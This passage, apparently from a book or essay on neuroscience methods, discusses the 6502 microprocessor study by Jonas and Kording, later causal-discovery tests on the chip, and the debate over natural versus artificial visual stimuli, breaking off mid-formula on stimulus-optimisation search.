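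Each of these parts has an explanation of its own. For example, a circuit that adds two bits, a and b, computes

sum = a XOR b and carry = a AND b

Given two bits, XOR gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and AND gives 1 only when both are. Engineers build circuits for these operations, called logic gates, from a few transistors each, and they join one-bit adders to add whole bytes. Someone who knows all this can predict what the chip will do with a program that nobody has run before. Jonas and Kording asked whether their analyses would lead towards such an account, which requires more than finding where on the chip something happens.

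### Wiring and damage

Jonas and Kording started with the 6502's wiring. Some neuroscientists hope that a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, will reveal how a brain works. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording had already presented an algorithm that uses such a map to sort cells into types. It assumes that each cell belongs to one hidden type, and that the chance of a connection between two cells depends on their types and the distance between them. They had tried it on the mouse retina, the nervous system of a worm and the part of the 6502 that contains the X, Y and S registers.

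On the chip, the algorithm grouped together transistors that store a value from one clock tick to the next. Two other groups consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Another group controlled whether the registers read from or wrote to a shared set of wires. In 2014 Jonas and Kording wrote that their method "automatically discovers the structure of a microprocessor". In 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive" and pointed out that the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

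The groups match real differences in how the transistors are connected, so the earlier claim had some basis. But Jonas and Kording could say what each group was for only because they had the original schematics. An anatomist who had the same groups but no schematics would know that some cells are wired alike, but would need another way to find out what they do.

The second analysis was a lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor into its "on" state, rather than removing it, and started each game. They counted a transistor as necessary for a game if the chip then failed to draw the first frame.

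| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

These numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one of them is slightly wrong. The error doesn't affect the result.

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. An experimenter who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that 186 of its transistors are each specific to one game, including some "Donkey Kong transistors", even though the chip went on sale six years before *Donkey Kong* existed.

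A general-purpose part could look specific to one game. Suppose jamming one transistor makes a particular carry in the adder always come out as 1. A game will start normally if its opening instructions never use that carry or only need it to be 1, but a game that needs a 0 there may crash. The outcomes differ because the games do different sums, even though the transistor has the same role in every game.

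The three games serve as the stimulus set. If Jonas and Kording had added a fourth, disabling some of the 186 transistors would probably have stopped that game too, and those transistors would have lost their label. Some of the 1,565 might have turned out to be necessary for it.

### Tuning, synchrony and rhythm

To draw tuning curves for transistors, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike. For each pixel that the chip sent to the screen, they counted a transistor's spikes over the preceding 100 time steps, then plotted the average count against the pixel's brightness. They used *Space Invaders* because it covered the range of brightness most evenly, though each game has only a few colours and so few brightness levels to test.

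A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some had tuning curves with a single peak, like a V1 cell with a preferred orientation, and others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording sorted the curves by eye into "simple" and "complex". They showed five examples, and knew from the chip's design that none of these transistors is directly related to the pixel's brightness.

They suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. For example, a transistor might switch often during a stage when the screen happens to be mostly bright and rarely during one when it is mostly dark. Its activity would then follow brightness even if it was being used to count something else. The red apples raised the same problem, but here the question can be settled with a wiring diagram.

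Jonas and Kording next analyzed the joint activity of 64 transistors, picked at random from those that spiked at close to the average rate. They recorded which of them were active at each moment during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Although most pairs were only very weakly correlated, the transistors did not act independently. When Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to break any link between transistors, the number active at the same moment followed a very different distribution. Neuroscientists had reported the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong group activity in real neurons, and often took it as a clue to how neurons interact.

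Some simple arithmetic shows why the combination is not surprising. Suppose each of n units is active with probability q, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the number active at once is

n · q(1 − q) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the units are independent, ρ is 0 and the bracket equals 1. With 64 units and a correlation of 0.05, it equals 4.15, so correlations barely visible in any one pair can make the group's variance about four times as large. This is true of any units, whatever they compute, so we learn little about how a chip or a retina works from a finding that fits both.

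Neuroscientists also record signals that average over many cells, such as the local field potential, the slow electrical signal around a group of neurons. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching in five regions of the chip and smoothing the result. The signals looked a lot like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some researchers take this pattern in the brain as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system settles by itself at a tipping point between order and disorder.

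A processor's rhythms are a by-product of the program's repeated steps, and their exact frequencies are almost no help in understanding how information moves through the chip. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks in the chip's power spectrum, since every transistor is the same kind of switch. They were surprised that it resembled spectra recorded from brains, and this resemblance weakens any inference from such a spectrum to what produced it.

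### Which region influences which

Granger causality is a standard way to look for influence between regions when an experimenter can only record. It compares two predictions of a signal Y. One uses only Y's own past, and the other also uses the past of a second signal, X:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + a₂₀Yₜ₋₂₀ + error

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + a₂₀Yₜ₋₂₀ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + b₂₀Xₜ₋₂₀ + error

If adding X reduces the errors, researchers say X "Granger-causes" Y. Jonas and Kording used 20 past steps, as here, and a version of the method that also accounts for the other recorded regions. They applied it to the averaged signals from the registers, the accumulator (a special register that holds the results of arithmetic), the status bits (which record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero), and two parts of the decoder.

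This analysis came closest to the truth. It showed the decoder influencing the status bits and the registers influencing the accumulator, both of which are real links. But in *Donkey Kong* it also indicated that the two parts of the decoder communicate, although they work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Such wrong links can arise when two parts respond to the same event at slightly different times, because the earlier response helps predict the later one. Correct and incorrect links look alike on the diagram, and Jonas and Kording could separate them only because they knew the chip. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Kording said that the statisticians who develop such methods know they are not measuring causes, but that every experimentalist he had talked to about the methods wanted to read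 the results as causal.

### An analysis without labels

In their earlier analyses, Jonas and Kording mostly chose in advance which property or region to study. For the last one, they applied non-negative matrix factorization to the activity of all 3,510 transistors over 100,000 time steps. This algorithm approximates the activity as a combination of a few patterns, and they gave it no list of things to look for. They then compared each pattern with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew.

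Some of the patterns matched known signals in the chip very well. Two followed the two phases of the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. These signals matter, but knowing that a processor has a clock and uses memory explains very little about how it adds two numbers, and no pattern revealed the adder or the decoder.

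As in the MIT study of brain scans, people still made some of the choices. Jonas and Kording set the number of patterns at six because that gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed the matches that were easiest to interpret. They could name the patterns only because they had the 25 known signals to compare them with. A researcher studying a brain would have to compare the patterns with variables that somebody had thought to record.

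Jonas and Kording gave several reasons why this analysis fell short. Starting up three games uses only a small part of what a processor can do, and an algorithm can't find a pattern for an operation that never varies in its data. The method also assumes that patterns simply add up, which isn't true of transistors, and it looks for a flat list of patterns in a device organised in levels.

The study tried both natural stimuli and algorithms that choose their own categories, so it doesn't make a case for either. Jonas and Kording called the games a "naturalistic behavior" of the chip, since they are programs it was used for in practice. But the games were a large part of the problem, because a game uses many operations at once and a researcher can't tell which of them a transistor is involved in.

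Jonas and Kording wanted something more artificial. They wrote that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had done the same piece of arithmetic at every step. Suppose one program only adds and another only copies bytes. Transistors that stop the first program but not the second would be good candidates for parts of the adder. Testing a cell with gratings follows the same logic.

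They also thought better theories would have helped. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. This supports looking for a named concept, provided the researcher has good reason to think it belongs to the system. "Adder" would have been a good concept for describing this chip, unlike "Donkey Kong" or "pixel brightness". But none of the analyses would have suggested "adder" to someone who had never heard of it.

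### Objections to the comparison

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop before it was published, some people said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others told him he was "attacking a straw man", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor, thought the paper expressed something most thoughtful people in the field believed but had not said.

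The most common objection is that a brain is not a processor. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A processor runs any program on fixed hardware, while a brain has no separate software and changes its own connections as it learns. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. They evolved for particular tasks, such as recognising an angry face, whereas a small team of engineers designed the 6502 for general use. Sejnowski saw no reason to expect methods for studying one to work on the other.

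Jonas and Kording accepted most of these differences but argued that many of them make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also has no random variation and far fewer parts, and researchers can observe or alter every part. They saw little reason to expect a method that fails under these conditions to work on a brain. Lazebnik had given the same answer to biologists who said that cells were too complex for the radio comparison. Jonas later added that lesions are harder to interpret in the brain because it can recover from damage, an ability the chip lacks.

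This reply is strong for some of the analyses and weak for others, because a method's failure on a simple system should worry us only if the system is simpler in the respects the method depends on. The reply is strong for Granger causality, which infers influence from recordings, because the chip provided complete, noise-free recordings. It is weak for lesion studies, which work best when a part has a role tied to one kind of behaviour. General-purpose chips are designed so that every program shares the same parts, so there could never have been a "Donkey Kong transistor". There is good evidence, however, that the brain has regions for recognising faces. Jonas and Kording wrote that specialisation in a large mammalian brain far exceeds that in the processor, and that tuning curves are arguably better justified for brains, although they warned that the apparent modularity might be an illusion.

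A second complaint is that they used the methods naively. One person told Jonas that the paper only showed he was "a bad experimentalist". Others agreed with the criticism of every method except the one they used themselves. The paper does say that it tests the naive use of these methods, and that the tools were the classic ones that graduate students learn. Few neuroscientists would rely on a single analysis, or expect any one analysis to produce the whole hierarchy from transistors to instructions.

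In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster, a neuroscientist at Stanford, made the more specific criticism that Jonas and Kording never directly stimulated small groups of parts and watched what happened. A researcher who set the voltages on one transistor would soon learn how it works. Doing the same with a handful of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and larger groups would reveal an adder. With the wiring diagram, the researcher could then put together the hierarchy that an engineer wants.

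This would probably work on the chip, but only if the researcher chose the right groups. There are more than six trillion ways to pick four transistors out of 3,510. The wiring diagram would rule out nearly all of them, since the transistors in a gate are connected. But it doesn't show the boundaries between modules. Benster sees the same difficulty in the brain, where nobody knows what the modules are or whether a hierarchy of modules would describe it.

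Benster also compared the lesions with an experiment on larval zebrafish by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues. They recorded nearly every neuron in the fish's brain as it swam to hold its position against a moving pattern, then used a laser to destroy small groups of cells whose activity followed the task. Some fish then swam less vigorously, and destroying one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Benster suggested that such graded effects might teach us more than whether a chip runs or crashes. But Jonas and Kording recorded only whether the first frame appeared. If they had also compared later frames with normal ones, they might have found transistors whose damage spoiled a game without stopping it.

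The third objection is that Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of three games. They raised it themselves, and replied that adding a player would not have changed much, because the input would still have been a joystick and a few switches. They compared this to the reaching tasks that dominate research on movement, which are about as narrow. Jonas also said on Reddit that the chip can in principle run any program, so its range of behaviour is limited by what people run on it. That is true, but it supports the objection, because the study shows that these methods gave poor accounts with these three games and doesn't show how they would do with programs written for studying the chip.

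### Later work on the same chip

Jonas and Kording had hoped that other researchers would use processors to test their methods. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), Xinyue Wang and Kording used the same simulator and the same three games, this time scoring how well various methods can work out from recordings which transistors affect which.

They needed a list of correct answers first. The wiring diagram alone would not do, because it shows which transistors are connected but not the direction of influence. Instead they changed the state of one transistor at a time and compared every other transistor with its behaviour in an undisturbed run, over the next half-tick of the clock:

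effect of i on j = average of |xⱼ after changing i − xⱼ without the change|

If this was above zero, they counted i as a cause of j. They left out transistors whose activity duplicated another's and repeated the procedure at 320 points in time. In the first stretch of *Donkey Kong*, about 300 of some 36,000 pairs were causal.

They then scored each method by its average precision, which is roughly the share of the pairs it identifies as causal that really are. A perfect method scores 1. They also trained a neural network on pairs from *Donkey Kong* labeled with the right answers, and tested it on transistors it had not seen.

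| Game | Correlation | Mutual information | Granger causality | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Donkey Kong* | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| *Pitfall* | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| *Space Invaders* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The standard methods do much better than guessing, which would score about 0.01 because so few pairs are causal. On another common measure, how often a causal pair scores higher than a non-causal one, correlation reached 0.87 in *Donkey Kong*. Yet most of the links these methods report would be false. If a method found 240 of the 300 causal pairs and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other 35,700, it would report 1,785 false links, and only 12% of all the links it reported would be real. Researchers looking for rare connections in a large system will face the same problem, even with a fairly accurate method.

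The trained network did far better, including on two games that weren't in its training data. But it needed thousands of examples for which Wang and Kording had already found the right answer by intervening, so the result supports interventions at least as much as learning from data.

The interventions also showed that a transistor's effect depends on when it is disturbed. Changing transistor 452 affected a large part of the chip at one moment, because it acts on a transistor connected to the clock. At two earlier moments, the change affected only a few other transistors or almost none. Another transistor had no effect on any other when it was tested, although it was wired to its neighbours. So even a direct intervention shows a component's effect only for the state the system is in at the time.

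The chip has since become an established test case, and *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists it among the datasets for methods that infer causes. Most recently, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used it in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They collected ten systems with known explanations, including the 6502, which they describe at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions. For each system, they also made explanations they knew to be wrong. They then tested which of more than thirty measures of explanation quality could tell the correct explanations from the wrong ones.

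Measures based on observation alone were unreliable, however closely the explanation matched the system's output. The best measures change something in the system, make the matching change in the explanation and check that the two still agree. Even these could fail if they left alone the parts that the explanation calls irrelevant. In one of the tests, the explanation was that x sets m and m sets y, while the system really computed

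y = m OR (a XOR b)

As long as a and b are equal, the second part is 0 and the explanation is right for every value of x, so testing x and m will never reveal the mistake. Finding it requires setting a and b to different values, which the explanation gives a researcher no reason to do.

Méloux and colleagues designed a measure that does disturb these neglected parts, and it detected every kind of error they tried. It needed about 30 interventions in most systems, though catching rarer errors takes proportionally more. The measure can check a researcher's explanation, such as a proposal that certain transistors form an adder, but it can't generate one.

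## Natural images and movies as stimuli

Jonas and Kording learned little about single transistors from their video games because each game used many operations at once. Vision researchers had already encountered the same problem with photographs and films.

By 2000, some researchers had begun to show animals natural scenes as well as bars and gratings. One reason was that visual systems evolved among such scenes and may have mechanisms that only such scenes engage. Another was that some cells multiply two properties of a stimulus, so nobody can predict their responses by testing each property separately. Photographs vary in many properties at once, including some that the experimenter has never thought of. *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (2022) describes the hope that findings from simple stimuli also hold for natural ones, and a growing effort among retina researchers to test this.

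Properties tend to occur together in natural images. A picture that shows sky, for example, usually also shows a horizon and distant objects. An experimenter who uses only photographs may learn that a cell responds to some of these properties without learning which.

### Averaging the images before each spike

Experimenters know what changed between trials when they use gratings, but in a film almost everything changes. To work out what a cell responds to, they therefore need another method, and a common one is reverse correlation. The experimenter shows a long, varied sequence of images and records the time of every spike, then averages the images that were on the screen a fixed time before each spike, say 50 milliseconds. The result is the spike-triggered average.

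The method is simplest with white noise, such as a flickering checkerboard whose squares turn light or dark at random, independently of one another. A square that has no effect on the cell is light before about half the spikes and dark before the rest, so it averages to grey. A square that excites the cell when it is light averages to a shade lighter than grey.

In *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex*, Ringach (2004) credits Erich Sutter with the first full map of this kind for a cortical cell, in 1975. Sutter stored the stimulus and a cat neuron's spikes on separate tracks of one tape. On playback, the spikes controlled the brightness of an oscilloscope screen, so the stimulus appeared only when the cell had fired. A camera with its shutter held open added up the images. To look further back in time from each spike, Sutter changed the distance between two tape recorders.

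To see why natural images cause trouble, take a cell that simply adds up its inputs. Let x be the list of an image's properties, each measured as a difference from its own average, let w be the cell's weights and let r₀ be its background firing rate:

r = r₀ + w · x

average image before a spike = E[r x] / E[r] = C w / r₀

E is the average over all the images. C is the covariance of the stimuli, a table of how much each property varies and how closely each pair varies together. In white noise every property varies equally and no two vary together, so C only rescales the weights, and the average image is proportional to w.

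Now suppose that there are two properties, that each has a variance of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. The cell uses the first and ignores the second, so w = (1, 0). Then

C w = (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0.8)

The property the cell ignores looks four-fifths as important as the one it uses. The two usually occur together, so the ignored property was usually present when the cell fired.

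Since the experimenter chose the images and can calculate C, it seems easy to undo the damage by multiplying the average by the inverse of C. Here the inverse has the rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78), and

C⁻¹(1, 0.8) = (2.78 − 1.78, −2.22 + 2.22) = (1, 0)

This recovers the true weights only when the measured average is accurate. If a short recording gives an average of (1, 0.7), the corrected weights are (1.22, −0.28) instead of the true (1, 0). With a correlation of 0.98, an error of the same size would give roughly (3.5, −2.5). The correction relies on the occasions when the two properties differ, and if they rarely differ, the data from those occasions are mostly noise. This is a practical problem with natural images, because neighbouring points tend to be about equally bright.

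Researchers therefore use methods that limit the correction, at the risk of losing some real detail. Willmore and Smyth compared several of these methods on simulated simple cells in *Methods for first-order kernel estimation*, and noted that the whole procedure is more complex than the one for white noise.

More data will not help if the model of the cell is wrong. Suppose that a cell has a threshold, ignores b, and fires only when a exceeds 1, so that r = 10 · max(0, a − 1). The experimenter has three images, which appear equally often:

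| Image | a | b | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 10 |

An experimenter who assumes that the cell adds its inputs will find that r = 10b fits every response perfectly, so the correction gives all the weight to b, the property that the cell ignores. Showing the same three images a million times would not reveal the mistake, but a single image with b at 1 and a at 0 would. That image would eventually appear in white noise, but it may be very rare in natural scenes.

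### Natural scenes in the primary visual cortex

How much this matters depends on the cells and the question. In a 2003 study, researchers flashed photographs of natural scenes at anaesthetised ferrets, recorded from simple cells in V1, and compared each cell's spike-triggered average with its responses to gratings. Even without correction for the correlations in the photographs, the averages predicted each cell's preferred grating orientation very well (r = 0.91), but not its spatial-frequency tuning, meaning how fine a grating it preferred.

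The covariance C explains this. Natural images have much stronger coarse patterns than fine ones, so multiplying by C blurs a cell's map, which widens its stripes without rotating them. After a correction that limited the effect of noise, the maps predicted both preferred orientation (r = 0.96) and preferred spatial frequency (r = 0.89).

They concluded that a simple cell's preferences stay largely the same whatever the type of stimulus, which supports using gratings to measure orientation tuning. But when they used the maps to predict how strongly the cells would respond to the photographs, they found signs of nonlinear behaviour and of influences from outside the receptive field.

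Those outside influences were the subject of an earlier experiment. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They were testing a theory, developed by Olshausen and Field among others, that V1 represents natural scenes with a sparse code, in which each cell responds strongly to a few images and little to the rest. They made films that imitated what a cell would receive as a monkey's gaze jumped around a photograph, and showed each film in patches from one to four times the diameter of the receptive field. For a film of n frames, they measured sparseness as

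S = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/n), where A = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

A cell that responds equally to every frame has A = 1 and S = 0, while a cell that responds to only one frame has A = 1/n and S = 1, or 100%.

| Patch diameter, in receptive fields | Average sparseness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 62% |

The surroundings mostly suppressed the cells' responses, though they sometimes strengthened them. Different cells also became less alike in what they responded to.

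Vinje and Gallant tested whether the sparse code depended on natural scenes by showing 22 of the neurons rapid sequences of gratings, in patches one and two receptive fields wide. Sparseness did not differ significantly from its value with the natural films. Such a small sample might hide a modest difference, but the size of the patch seems to have mattered much more than its naturalness. Knierim and Van Essen had already shown with short bars that stimuli around a cell's receptive field change its response. Research on natural vision added a reason to stimulate that surrounding area, since real scenes always fill it, and a theory of what the suppression might be for.

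### The exchange of 2005

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published opposing articles on whether researchers should move further toward natural stimuli. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) started from the field's aim of understanding how the brain processes what an animal actually encounters. That requires knowing what natural stimuli are like and how neurons respond to them. Most of the field's ideas had come from simple stimuli, but Felsen and Dan doubted that these were enough on their own and considered natural stimuli "vital".

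They could point to an experiment from their own group. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) recorded from 50 V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats. They first identified each cell's preferred features, typically a small patch of stripes. Then, for every natural image, they made a matching image that looked like random speckle but had the same overall contrast and contained exactly as much of the preferred feature. If only the preferred features matter to a cell, it should respond equally to both images.

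Simple cells were, on average, about as sensitive to their preferred feature in natural images as in random ones. Complex cells were markedly more sensitive to it in natural images. The leading models of complex cells did not predict this difference, which also appeared in another set of cells whose preferred features had been identified with gratings. To find the cause, Felsen and colleagues made artificial images that shared only some properties of natural ones. Any image is a sum of gratings, and the cells' sensitivity rose when the gratings lined up with one another as they do at the edge of an object, while the strength of the gratings made no difference.

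Natural images were essential to noticing the effect, but explaining it required artificial ones, because the strength of the gratings and their alignment always occur together in photographs.

Rust and Movshon's *In praise of artifice* (2005) took the opposing side. They agreed that a good theory of vision must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but objected to using such scenes to build the theory. Their main evidence was the history of research on V1. The standard model of the 1980s passed an image through one filter for a simple cell, or two for a complex cell, and turned the output into spikes. By 2005 researchers had added more filters, along with mechanisms that adjust a cell's sensitivity according to light level and contrast, adaptation to recent stimuli, suppression from outside the receptive field, and a more realistic account of how spikes arise. They had discovered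 all of these with synthetic stimuli.

On this view, models that left out known mechanisms made the poor predictions that had led Olshausen and Field to say that most of V1 was still unexplained. Rust and Movshon pointed out that spike-triggered methods "are not model-free". Anyone who uses one is fitting a particular model, and researchers had usually fitted some version of the old one. A model without suppression from the surroundings will do badly on pictures that fill the surroundings, so its failure is not evidence of unknown mechanisms.

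They also asked what would happen if a model that included every known mechanism still failed on natural scenes. The failure would show that something was missing, but not what. To find out, researchers would have to go back to stimuli that isolate one mechanism at a time.

Rust and Movshon saw a use for natural stimuli at the start of research as well as at the end. They described discovery as having two phases. In the first, researchers explore a system with whatever makes it respond, and for cells in the higher visual areas, natural images may be the best or even the only way to begin. In the second, researchers build models and test them with stimuli designed for the purpose. Rust and Movshon judged that research on V1 had reached the second phase.

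The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because most researchers had used synthetic stimuli for forty years, so most discoveries would have come from them whichever kind was better. Rust and Movshon also wrote that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the new model could not capture. But they acknowledged that nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell, so it had not been properly tested. The extra sensitivity of complex cells might have been a counterexample, or the full model might have explained it.

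Their argument about control is much stronger. In the example of the cell with a threshold, only an image that separates a from b can answer the question, and an experimenter who relies on natural images may take a long time to find one.

In 2008 Mante and colleagues built a model of the early visual system from responses to gratings at various light levels and contrasts, then used it to predict responses to natural scenes. In Medical Xpress (2008), the neuroscientist Garrett Stanley called the work "a long-needed bridge between the two stimulus worlds". The model predicted the responses successfully even though, as Mante and colleagues said, it left out some known mechanisms.

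Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, examined a model of V1 that they had fitted to people's ratings of how bad various distortions looked in a large database of photographs. The model predicted the ratings well, but it failed to reproduce a basic fact of vision, that a striped pattern is harder to see against a background of similar stripes than against different ones.

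The photographs were varied, but few of them tested this effect clearly, so a model could score well without reproducing it. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues used simple striped patterns to expose the fault and adjust the model, which still did well on the photographs afterwards. A large natural dataset can therefore miss an effect that a few artificial images would show clearly.

### Three explanations for the same brain areas

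Rust and Movshon thought natural images would be most useful for studying the higher visual areas. Several areas of the human brain respond more to pictures of places than to pictures of objects, and researchers had proposed at least three accounts of what these areas represent. One was Fourier power, the strength of coarse and fine patterns at different orientations. Another was the distance to the things in the scene, and the third was what kinds of things they are. Supporters of each account had usually picked or altered their images to vary the property that interested them.

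Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, tried to settle the matter with a broad set of photographs. Four people viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes while lying in a brain scanner. The researchers described each photograph in three ways: nine numbers for Fourier power, five categories of distance, and 19 labels for objects such as "sky", "vehicle" and "land mammal". They used each description to build an encoding model, which predicts a voxel's response from the stimulus. They fitted the models to responses to 1,260 of the photographs and tested them on the other 126.

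All three models predicted the areas' responses and reproduced the findings of the earlier studies, most clearly for distance and object categories. The areas responded more to far scenes than to near ones, and more to buildings and landscapes than to animals. The object-category model gave slightly better predictions overall, but not in every area or every person.

Two models that predict equally well may be right about different things or the same thing. To find out, Lescroart and colleagues combined them and checked whether the predictions improved. Suppose that model A explains 30% of the variance in a voxel's responses, model B explains 28%, and the two together explain 32%. Then

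explained only by A = 32 − 28 = 4%

explained only by B = 32 − 30 = 2%

explained by either = 30 + 28 − 32 = 26%

These numbers are made up, but the real results had the same pattern. Each of the three models mostly explained what the other two also explained, and only the object-category model explained anything more. Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was "no good basis" for preferring any one account.

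The correlations came from the photographs themselves. Distant scenes often contain sky, and they have thin horizon lines that add fine horizontal detail. Some correlations may have come from the way people take photographs. For example, only 62 of the images contained fruit or vegetables, and in 32 of those the subject was less than two feet away. V1 seemed to be tuned to fruit, which Lescroart and colleagues attributed to the strong contrast of the fruit pictures.

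The correlations between properties from different models were mostly weak, averaging 0.11 in magnitude. To see whether such weak correlations could cause so much overlap, Lescroart and colleagues simulated 761 voxels with known weights. When the weights were partly random, the analysis could still separate the three models. When they used weights estimated from the real scene areas, the overlap returned. The average correlation was misleading because these areas respond most to the properties that are correlated with each other, such as distance, sky and buildings.

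A set of images in which one property varies can still have this problem. Lescroart and colleagues analysed the pictures from two earlier studies that had explained scene-area responses by distance or the size of the space, and found that fine horizontal detail increased with distance in those pictures too. An experiment with filtered images and simple shapes had separated the accounts better. One scene area responded more to horizontal and vertical patterns than to slanted ones, even with no scene in view. Fourier power therefore has some effect of its own, but the experiment could not show how much it contributes to the area's response to an ordinary photograph.

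Lescroart and colleagues proposed searching very large collections of photographs for a set that keeps the full natural range of each property but weakens the correlations between properties. They advised against filtering out a troublesome property, because the visual system is nonlinear and may restore what the filter removed.

### Between gratings and photographs

The debate continues. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, argues that both sides want to describe a system over a wide range of inputs, using stimuli that engage its normal mechanisms. Spots or gratings are enough for a cell that simply adds its inputs, but this approach fails further from the eye.

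White noise works well in the retina and for many cells in V1, but in V4 and beyond a cell may respond only to particular shapes, which random squares will practically never form. Victor regards natural images as a shortcut to the small fraction of possible stimuli that such a cell responds to.

Noise and gratings are attractive stimuli because researchers know their mathematical properties exactly. Victor thinks natural images may eventually offer something similar, because the physical processes that produce them limit what they can look like. For example, the power of the patterns in a natural scene falls with their frequency f as 1/f², so patterns ten times as fine have a hundredth of the power. Someone who steps forward into a natural scene sees another natural scene, in which everything ahead looks bigger. The statistics of natural scenes must therefore stay the same when an image is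 enlarged, which requires a 1/f² spectrum.

This is still far from what an experimenter needs. Images constrained only to have a 1/f² spectrum do not look at all natural, and Victor presents the rest of the idea as a hope. Knowing the statistics would show which links between properties to expect, but it would not break them.

Synthetic textures offer a compromise. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes how researchers make them. They run a photograph of a texture through a simulated population of V1 cells and measure statistics of the cells' responses, including the correlations between them. Then they gradually adjust an image of white noise until its statistics match the photograph's. For comparison, they make a second image matching only the strength of the gratings that make up the photograph.

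*Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* reports that V1 neurons respond equally to the two kinds of image on average, while neurons in V2, the next visual area, respond more to the naturalistic kind. Two photographs could not have shown this as clearly, because they would differ in many other ways. But the researchers chose which image statistics to match, so they could still miss a cell that responds to something other than those statistics.

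Some questions are still easier to answer with noise. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) recorded from the output neurons of the marmoset retina. Many of these cells respond to contrast between light and dark patches within their receptive field, even when the total amount of light stays the same. To find out how large the patches must be, Sridhar and colleagues blurred the stimulus by different amounts, fed it to a model of each cell and looked for the blur that gave the best predictions. With white noise, the best blur was about 40 to 50 micrometres on the retina, roughly the size of the cells that supply these neurons with signals.

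A naturalistic film revealed no such size. Blurring either made no difference or made the predictions worse, because the film had very little fine detail to remove. But the film showed that contrast within the receptive field affects several types of cell under fairly natural conditions, which the noise could not have shown. Sridhar and colleagues concluded that artificial stimuli may still be better for studying specific parts of visual processing.

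Other researchers are more concerned about relying on simple stimuli. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) calls a limited set of them "inadequate" for finding the key properties of visual responses. *Investigating orientation adaptation following naturalistic film viewing* (2025) tested people for adaptation, the change in how orientations look after prolonged exposure to one of them, and found that live-action film did not produce it reliably. The paper suggests that the strong effects in earlier research might be a product of simple stimuli, or that viewers may just have needed longer exposure to the film. Both explanations are plausible, since gratings show one orientation strongly and steadily.

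*Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2025) recommends studying the areas that respond to faces, places and other categories with natural images that sample the world broadly. *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion* (2025) proposes making such images with an AI image generator, because real photographs vary in too many ways to select and control easily. This could help to produce the rare combinations that Lescroart and colleagues wanted, such as a distant scene without a horizon. However, a generator learns from existing pictures and may reproduce the same correlations between properties, so experimenters would still have to measure which properties occur together in the generated images.

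## Searching for the stimulus a neuron responds to most

Researchers have to choose a collection of photographs before recording starts, and it may not include the image that a given cell would respond to most. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) observe in *XDream* that neuroscientists have traditionally found effective stimuli through "intuition, insights from previous studies, and luck". The hand that someone waved in front of Gross's screen is an example of luck.

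An algorithm can choose each new image for the experimenter, based on the cell's responses to earlier ones. Connor and colleagues pioneered this approach in the higher visual areas in the late 2000s, and it became much more powerful once neural networks could generate images and predict how cells would respond to them.

### Climbing towards a stronger response

The basic idea is to change an image a little, keep the change if the cell fires more, and repeat. Take the made-up cell that multiplies two properties, r = 20 · max(0, a) · max(0, b). Two laboratories recorded silence from it because each held one property at 0. Suppose a search starts from an image with just a little of b, at (0.98, 0.2), where the cell fires at 3.9 spikes per second. At each step the algorithm computes

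new image = image + 0.02 · ∇r

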